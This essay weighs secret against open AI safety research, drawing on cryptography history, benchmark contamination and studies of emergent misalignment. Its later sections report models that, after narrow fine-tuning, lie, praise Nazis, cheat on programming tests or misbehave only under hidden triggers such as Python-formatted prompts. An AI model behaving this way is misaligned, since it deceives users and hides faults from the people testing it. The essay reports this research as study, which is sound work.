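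Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law, so a court might one day narrow it. The analysis also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, to which the Act does apply. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty also excludes national defence. In the United States, freedom of information law exempts properly classified documents, so researchers can't use it to obtain CAISI's classified results.

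### The case for a secret national programme

Some people want the state to do much more of this work itself, in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. The essay quickly made him widely known (Fortune, 2025), and he later founded a hedge fund that invests in AI.

In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in all mental work, would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to join it more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He saw a public computing service for academics as one of the well-meant proposals that misjudged what was coming.

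His argument for doing safety work inside such a project begins with the risk of theft. He thought a company couldn't protect its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, because that takes strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physically guarded data centres. Once a rival state has the weights, the company's own precautions no longer matter, because that state decides how carefully to use the model.

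Competition makes this worse. A company that delays a training run for three months because of worrying test results may fall behind, whereas a national project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner doubted that ordinary regulation could work when the situation might change every week. He also trusted elected governments, which have courts and long experience controlling armies, more than chief executives with the same power.

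Others took up the idea. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a scenario of government control. By late 2026 the intelligence chief had a task force, but the companies had not merged.

The main objection is that nobody outside the project could check its safety work. If its researchers concluded that a new model does not deceive its operators, they could not publish their tests for universities to repeat, and the officials reading their report would be in a hurry to beat China. An honest mistake could go unnoticed until the model caused harm.

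Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would be competent. American officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi his first funding for atomic research, which was only $6,000, and they later ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, so Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project. Senators would then have a say in who ran the project, but they would still have no way to test the model.

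### How open researchers found public-key cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, lets us compare secret and open research because governments have released some of their early secret work. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, a British government cryptographer at GCHQ, found a way around this after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report described a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper can't make out the speech, but the receiver can subtract the noise she added.

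In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled lying in bed one night and wondering whether written messages could work the same way. He proved in a few minutes that they could. His secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, stressed that this was a proof of principle and not yet a usable method.

In what is now called public-key cryptography, each user has two keys. Anyone can encode a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decode it. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product, which others use to encode messages. Decoding them requires the two primes. Finding that 3,233 is 53 × 61 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes when the product is hundreds of digits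 long. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon added a method based on raising numbers to secret powers.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, without knowing of the British work. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA. The dates of the secret reports and open papers in Ellis's account give these lags:

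| Discovery | Secret report | Open paper | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on multiplying primes | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| A method based on secret powers | 21 January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

Once they had the idea, the open researchers moved faster. Ellis and his colleagues took almost four years to turn his proof into a usable method, while Diffie and Hellman published one five months after their first paper. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make it work. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an account from the historical centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), they had solved the problem a month later. In 1977 open researchers also published a type of public-key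 code that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated, although it turned out to be weak.

GCHQ kept quiet long after public-key cryptography was public knowledge. Diffie suspected something, and in a pub in 1982 he asked Ellis how he had invented it. Ellis would not discuss it. In December 1997, Gutmann told a mailing list of cryptographers that Ellis's history had appeared on a GCHQ website (*UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, 1997). That month GCHQ began to put online six papers written between 1970 and 1987, as Times Higher Education reported in *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Diffie accepted that its cryptographers had made the same discovery independently.

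### A method of attack that stayed secret for 16 years

Open researchers took much longer to find differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers. It applies to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using a secret key and eight published tables. An attacker can't follow a single message far through the rounds, because the unknown key changes it in each one.

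In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference between them. DES combines both messages with the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference that enters each table. Some output differences are then more common than others. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to the first table produce the same output difference. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come from only two pairs. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use such patterns to work out the key.

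Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the rest of IBM's design team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They chose DES's tables to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept quiet so as not to weaken America's lead in cryptography. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. Public research lagged by about 16 years, and IBM's design criteria became public only after 20.

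This history supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, because IBM's secret safety work was good. Biham and Shamir needed about 160 trillion chosen messages to break the full DES cipher, which made their attack impractical. But secrecy protected only the users of DES, because designers elsewhere had not known what to guard against. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) shows that the same method also worked against several newer ciphers, including FEAL from the Japanese company NTT.

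It also left people guessing about DES itself. Many suspected that IBM or the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables, when in fact the tables were unusually strong. On the length of the key, the critics were on firmer ground, because they had all the information they needed. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try 10¹² of them a second, so it would need

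7.2 × 10¹⁶ / 10¹² = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours,

to try them all.

Even after IBM's team broke its silence, outsiders could not find out everything it had known. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to say.

The known lags may be misleadingly short, because they come only from secrets that outsiders rediscovered and governments or companies later admitted. If the NSA found a method in 1974 that nobody outside has found since, it would not appear in the comparison.

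### How far AI safety resembles cryptography

Open cryptographers could catch up because the problem was mathematical. Ellis made his discovery without a computer, and Diffie and Hellman didn't need GCHQ's machines or files to repeat it. IBM's cipher was fully public, so Biham and Shamir could test their attack on the same cipher that banks were using. The Human Genome Project was in a similar position when competing with Celera, since both could sequence the same DNA.

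Some AI safety research is like this. A mathematician might prove that a weak but trusted model can catch certain kinds of cheating by a stronger one. She would not need a secret model, and she could still publish the proof even if someone in a classified programme had found it years earlier. Such a result could also remain useful for a long time, whereas findings about one model age much faster. If a leading model keeps its place for about seven weeks, the lead would change about 25 times in 3 years 4 months, the lag for Cocks's method.

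Experimental methods in cryptography and AI safety are only partly comparable. Biham and Shamir used FEAL to develop the first version of their attack, then applied it to DES. A safety researcher can similarly develop a lie detector on an open-weight model, but she can't use it on the model she is worried about if that model runs only on a military network.

Testing a secret model is closer to testing a secret cipher, which open cryptographers found much harder. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that would let officials listen in with legal permission. It used an NSA cipher called Skipjack, whose design was classified. Five outside experts examined the cipher under security rules and reported no serious weakness, but other researchers couldn't check their work. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device that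 used the same system and found a way for users to evade the government's access. He did this without seeing the cipher, much as a tester with black-box access can find faults in a model. Open researchers couldn't study the cipher itself until the NSA declassified it in 1998. Within a year, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, though not on the full cipher.

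## When publishing safety research helps and when it harms

When Matt Blaze published a flaw he had found in the Clipper system, the public learned that the device did not work as promised, and people who wanted to evade the government's access learned how. Safety researchers who find a fault in an AI model face the same dilemma. It is harder for publicly funded researchers, because taxpayers can reasonably expect to see the research they paid for.

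### What publication adds

Once a safety method is public, other researchers can look for mistakes in it and every developer can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies with closed models often adopt techniques that researchers developed on open-weight ones. Publication also lets voters and legislators see what laboratories are working on. The London policy institute Chatham House says that closed development concentrates power over AI in a few companies, a risk it thinks policy debates often ignore.

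Researchers check each other's published work less often than supporters of openness would like. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and the method would usually miss replications published after the original paper. Publication makes these checks possible, but someone still has to fund them.

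### Findings that attackers can use

Computer security has a well-tested way of handling dangerous findings. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker, waits perhaps a month for a repair and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* why this often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves, and the maker can repair it within weeks and send the repair to users over the internet.

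Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits, which can be as hard to change as locks. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and software updates cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider the other benefits of science, which might still outweigh the harm.

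OpenAI borrowed the software practice in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages instead. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. According to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), one critic suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI also had nothing to patch, so it could only hope that websites and readers would use the extra months to prepare.

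Even defensive tools can help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to learn how to detect such articles. When the team filtered Grover's articles through its detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

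People can also use safety methods for purposes their inventors would reject. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that a technique for making a model refuse to explain bomb-making can also make it refuse questions about history. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their chatbots must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. Secrecy would probably have changed little in this case, because Chinese companies have capable researchers and need such methods to make useful products.

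### The dispute over human feedback

A safety method can also speed up AI development by making models more useful. Researchers have argued about this for years in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

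Paul Christiano began writing about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, where his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people's ratings from the start. Christiano wanted a basic method that worked so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as training models on questions whose answers people can't easily judge. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, and the company later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

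Soon afterwards Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought that the chat format, easy access and public ignorance of recent progress explained much more of ChatGPT's success than RLHF did. He believed that training on examples of good conversations instead would have had a very similar effect.

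Their estimates then moved closer together. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, which Christiano could accept. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, expecting much of the new money to go directly towards advanced AI. A later comment pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the commenter considered it economically unviable. If Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, that would suggest RLHF mattered a great deal, but the only evidence that it had done so was an outsider's guess.

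None of these figures measures the effect of publication. OpenAI could have built ChatGPT with a secret version of RLHF, so publishing the method mainly helped competitors catch up sooner. It also gave every developer a way to train models to refuse harmful requests.

Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture calls this argument dangerous, because markets come close to efficiency only under heavy competition. When few people are working on a problem, one team's choice of project can make a technology arrive sooner.

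In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave took almost the opposite view of commercially useful safety work. He wanted researchers to develop safety methods effective enough to give companies a competitive advantage, because the world is only as safe as its least safe model. Others propose making models better at safety research in particular. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues against prioritizing this, since more capable models will probably learn the skill anyway, and making them trustworthy is harder.

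### How public tests lose their value

Publishing a test can ruin it even if nobody misuses it. Developers train models on internet text, and a model trained on the test's answers may reproduce them. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used such tasks partly to judge how far a model could act on its own, one of the risks it tracked.

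Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug that programmers have already fixed in public software. The model gets a description of the bug and the old code, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) presented an audit in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID number alone.

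OpenAI also examined 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In most of these, the tests demanded something that the description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. If the other 418 problems are sound, a model that can't guess or remember such details should score no more than about

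418 / 500 ≈ 84%.

The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain, so some of the apparent progress may have come from memorization.

Publishing the SWE-bench Verified problems let models learn the answers, but it also let outsiders inspect the flawed tests. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark itself and rates it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. If OpenAI had kept the problems private, outsiders would have had to trust the benchmark, even though three experts had approved every problem and missed these flaws.

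When a safety test leaks into a model's training data, the effect depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised a test of hacking skill looks more dangerous than it is, which causes a false alarm. It is worse if the model has memorised a test of honesty, because it then looks safer than it is.

OpenAI recommends that researchers write tests privately, or at least protect published ones with passwords. Researchers can also add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the test and leave it out of the training data. The string works only if every developer looks for it.

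### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can repair it, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Once people download a model's weights, the developer has none of these options for their copies, and users can train the safeguards away. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the irreversibility dilemma. Some protection may survive if the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this useful but warn of filtering mistakes and difficulties at large scale.

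OpenAI dealt with this problem in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that, because the company could do little after release, it gave more weight than before to how much harm the model would add beyond existing technology. It therefore compared gpt-oss with existing open and closed models. Releasing a new model adds little danger if it only gives attackers what they can already get cheaply.

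*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports such comparisons but notes that one at release is not enough, because users can retrain the model later. Each release also raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten models come out one after another, each 10% more useful to attackers than the last. Each looks harmless compared with the one before it, but the tenth is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as useful as the model attackers had at the start. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders some warning and a chance to prepare.

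### What misuse has occurred

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on OECD incident records up to August 2026, finds strong evidence of AI misuse for cyberattacks and fraud, with rapid growth. It reports far fewer real-world incidents involving biological misuse. For catastrophic risks, the evidence comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

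These findings concern the misuse of AI systems. They don't show how often a published safety paper contributed to that misuse, so they don't settle whether researchers should publish less. A fraudster who imitates someone's voice, for example, may have bought a commercial product. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. It is also unclear whether biological attacks are rare because of good safeguards, the difficulty of the laboratory work or luck.

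### A rule for deciding

Whether to publish depends largely on what attackers would know anyway. Let H be the total harm if attackers use a result, q the chance that they would not have found it without the publication, and G the gain to defenders. Publishing does more good than harm if

H × q < G.

Suppose a researcher finds a way around the filters of several chatbots. With invented figures, attackers could do $50 million of harm with it, and developers who read her paper would prevent $10 million of harm from similar attacks:

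| Chance that attackers would not have found it (q) | Added harm | Gain to defenders | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 20% | $10 million | $10 million | No difference |
| 60% | $30 million | $10 million | No |

The answer changes at q = G / H, which is 20% here. A fuller calculation would also reduce G to account for the chance that defenders would have found the weakness themselves. That chance may be high because large technology companies employ many AI researchers.

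Attackers also differ in skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are able to use a result but not to discover it. The $50 million could divide up as follows, again with invented figures:

| Attackers | Possible harm | Would not have found it | Could use it | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers | $30 million | 5% | 100% | $1.5 million |
| Criminal groups | $15 million | 80% | 75% | $9 million |
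| Amateurs | $5 million | 100% | 5% | $0.25 million |

The added harm is $10.75 million, slightly more than the gain. Suppose the researcher leaves out her working code. Amateurs can no longer use the result, and only half of the criminal groups can, which reduces the added harm to $7.5 million. If developers still gain $9 million from the description, she should publish without the code.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, and ignore the common argument that q is very small because another team will soon publish the same result. If five teams each publish because they expect the other four to and think their own paper makes no difference, attackers get the result from all five.

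The rule is least helpful for rare disasters. If a result could cause $5 billion of harm and would benefit defenders by $10 million, publishing is worthwhile only if q is below 0.2%, and nobody can accurately estimate a probability that small. A hundred papers worth $10 million each would not make up for one such disaster. This is the best argument for caution, and it applies most clearly to weapons that have no good defence.

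Supporters of openness can reply that secrecy carries a similar risk, because it hides flaws in safeguards from outsiders who might have caught them in time. They also doubt companies' motives. Chatham House notes that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 on ethical grounds and later did not provide even basic documentation for GPT-4. Critics have asked whether such decisions protect market value as much as they protect the public. A company can have both motives, so outsiders need it to give a reason they can examine.

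### Publishing in part

Researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each compromise has a cost, and some no longer count as open research, whose results anyone may read and reuse:

| Practice | What it protects | What it costs in scrutiny | Still open research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | Users, while developers make repairs | Outsiders can't check the finding during the delay | Yes, if the delay has an end |
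| Private test sets | The test's value as a measurement | Outsiders can't spot bad questions or repeat the test | Partly, if the results are public |
| Results without methods | The public, from less skilled attackers | Readers have to trust the result | Only in a weak sense |
| Vetted readers | Sensitive details | Only chosen people can find mistakes | No, apart from any public conclusions |
| LAION's graded security levels | Dangerous models and experiments | Outsiders can't inspect work at the higher levels | Yes, where the results come out |

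Delaying disclosure limits openness less than other restrictions on publishing do, but it helps only if someone can fix the flaw during the delay. A company can retrain a closed model in that time, but it can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Keeping test questions private is easy to justify because the tests would no longer measure what they are meant to if the questions were published. A public institute could reduce the drawbacks of this secrecy by letting outside experts check the questions and by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

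A result published without its method can still warn the public, but others can't build on it. GovAI describes even more restrictive options for evaluators inside companies. Under one, the developer could block publication of the findings but would have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment, so readers would at least know it had taken place.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed attack scenarios for trusted technical bodies. This may be the safest way to handle the most dangerous findings, and vetted readers can do more with the full evidence.

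Somebody also has to decide which findings to restrict. Navaie fears that an exception for dangerous information could become "a cover for selective opacity" and proposes a committee that includes people from outside the study. It would record who could misuse the result and how, how much harm they might do, whether a milder restriction would be enough, and when to reconsider. The public would see the members' names and the kind of material they withheld. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members had not taken part in the first decision. A company with a real safety reason should be able to meet these conditions without revealing the dangerous details.

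LAION's laboratories would need a procedure of this kind. Schuhmann and colleagues modeled them on biology laboratories, where sealed rooms contain the microbes and researchers can still publish what they learn. In some AI safety research, the knowledge itself must be contained, because a laboratory could lock up a dangerous model and still enable others to build one by publishing a good description of how to do it.

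## What open research has found, and how late it arrived

Outside researchers publish far more about AI safety than they did when LAION wrote its petition. In 2026, a language model classified every paper that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, based on its title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety research.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers | All accepted papers |
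|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Some of the growth from 9 papers to 999 may come from authors writing "safety" in their abstracts more often now that the subject is popular, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

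Researchers with no link to a known safety organisation or specialist funder account for about 85% of the growth in safety papers between 2019 and 2026. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available. Many of these outside researchers probably work at universities, but the analysis did not count ordinary government grants, so it can't show how much of the growth the public paid for. Among the specialist funders, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next largest charity appears in ten.

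Google DeepMind's staff wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI's 74 and Anthropic's 51. Together, these are at most a tenth of the total, since some papers may involve more than one of the companies. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107, so its researchers often join projects that others lead.

The papers are spread unevenly across topics. Interpretability accounts for 657, more than a quarter, and training models to behave well accounts for 457. Another 55 cover tests for dangerous capabilities. Only nine deal with control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its users. Five study models that researchers have deliberately given a fault, and three deal with biological risks. The true numbers are higher, because the count assigns each paper only one topic and leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears.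 Even so, academics who need conference papers for their careers seem to have little reason to choose the topics with the fewest papers.

### Emergent misalignment

We can't tell from a count of papers whether any of them made AI safer. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues released one that probably did, describing what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it.

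The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Filan (2025), who interviewed Evans for a podcast, called the behaviour "comically evil". About 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled the programming tasks. In a comparison set, users asked for the same kind of insecure code for teaching purposes. A model trained on that set seemed to behave normally, which suggests that the harmful intent implied by the first set mattered more than the code itself.

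Betley's team did this as customers, through an interface that OpenAI provided for fine-tuning GPT-4o. This gave the researchers a form of grey-box access without seeing the weights. Evans leads Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had recommended a grant of $1,171,120 to set up his research group, though for work on dangerous capabilities in general. Charity therefore paid for much of the discovery, while public universities employed some of the authors.

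OpenAI took up the finding within four months. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it and got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car repairs. They then looked for the cause inside the model:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
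2. A second neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, broke this activity down into 2.1 million features. Each feature is a pattern that tends to accompany a particular kind of text, and only a few are active at once.
3. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become, and kept the top 1,000.
4. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it began to misbehave, and weakened it in the fine-tuned model to see whether it stopped.

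Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. Wang and colleagues called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Its activity distinguished the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before a model's answers showed any trouble, so they proposed using it as an early warning. They also reported that training on 200 more examples, all harmless, made the misbehaviour disappear. Outsiders could not have done the internal analysis, because only OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights.

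By the end of 2025, Anthropic researchers had found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests could become misaligned in other ways too. They reduced the effect by 75 to 90% with a method called inoculation prompting, which two other groups had published that year. Daniel Tan, a co-author of the original discovery, led one of those groups. During training, the developer adds an instruction that allows the bad behaviour, for example by saying that cheating is fine in this exercise. The model is then less likely to learn that it is the kind of assistant that cheats, and the developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

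A leading company changed how it trained its models less than a year after an outside discovery. Anthropic might have noticed the problem anyway, since its own models were learning to cheat. But its researchers built on the published work, and this is one of the clearest effects open safety research has had on a developer.

### Checking the companies' remedies

In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues, several of them from the original team, tested whether the remedies worked. They trained GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the usual test questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

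| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have passed all four models. Training on harmless examples afterwards, as Wang and colleagues had suggested, also left misalignment that this test missed. After 10,000 such examples, fifty times as many as OpenAI had needed, a model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions but still gave some in the Python format. In another experiment, the training set contained poisonous recipes, but only for fish. The model misbehaved when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but behaved well before that.

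Models trained with inoculation prompting could also misbehave when a later instruction resembled the one used in training, and sometimes when it said the opposite. They did so less when they were trained on answers they had written themselves, or on examples that included written reasoning. In one test with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding reasoning helped reduce the rate of this misbehavior from 18.4% to 3.1%.

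This does not prove that Claude has the same hidden fault. Anthropic's training includes both features that helped, and it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards, whereas Dubiński and colleagues used only small-scale training on fixed examples. Settling the matter would require knowing what was in Claude's training data and looking for situations that resemble it, which only Anthropic can do or permit.

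Charities again paid for much of the work. Coefficient Giving supported three of the five authors, Schmidt Sciences also supported Evans, and a fellowship supported Dubiński. To its credit, OpenAI let the team fine-tune its models without the usual safety filters. This helped outsiders show that a remedy OpenAI's own researchers had proposed could hide the problem.

### Tracing the fault in open models

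Emergent misalignment also occurs in open-weight models, so university researchers could look for its causes without a company's help. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of internal comparison as OpenAI, using four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening one brought a misaligned model almost back to normal.

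To find out where such features come from, they then searched a million web documents from an openly available training collection for text that activated the features, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the idea that a model learns what a villain is like from ordinary human writing, and that bad examples in fine-tuning only bring the character out. But a match does not prove the cause, just as it doesn't when researchers trace an answer in Olmo's training text. To prove it, someone would have to train a model without stories about villains.

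Vetter and colleagues work at the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute, a German AI centre funded mainly with public money. Their finding comes closest of any in this section to what LAION had in mind, because other researchers can get both the models and the text. Developers could eventually use such research to decide which documents to leave out. But the paper appeared only in August 2026, and no developer is known to have changed its practice because of it.

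White-box access to open models may also help researchers predict emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any harmful fine-tuning. They could partly predict from this activity how well aligned the model's answers to each question would be after the fine-tuning. If this also works on large models, a developer could check a model for weak spots before training it further.

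### The age of the models that researchers test

GPT-4o was nine months old when Betley's team published, but its age mattered little because the fault also appeared in newer models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that a model's age does not predict how long a finding will last. Measurements of what models can do tend to go out of date sooner than explanations of why they go wrong.

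Researchers often make such measurements on old or weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The model in the typical paper was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

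That figure may exaggerate the delay. Most authors did not say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may also be more careful about choosing a current model, so the true gap could lie between the two figures. Part of the gap comes from researchers testing a company's cheap model when a better one is available, rather than from delay. The papers cover practical uses of AI, so the gap in safety research may be smaller or larger.

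Either way, readers can easily be misled, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole. Someone who reads that AI can't diagnose a disease may not learn that the authors tested a small model from two years earlier. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to current models and to require authors to report exactly which model they used and how. A public research council could do both fairly cheaply.

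### A biology trial and the models that overtook it

Some delays are harder to avoid. By early 2025, language models had begun to outscore experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether they could help a beginner with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. Earlier laboratory studies, including a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos laboratory, had involved at most ten people.

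From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus, using harmless materials. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

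| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
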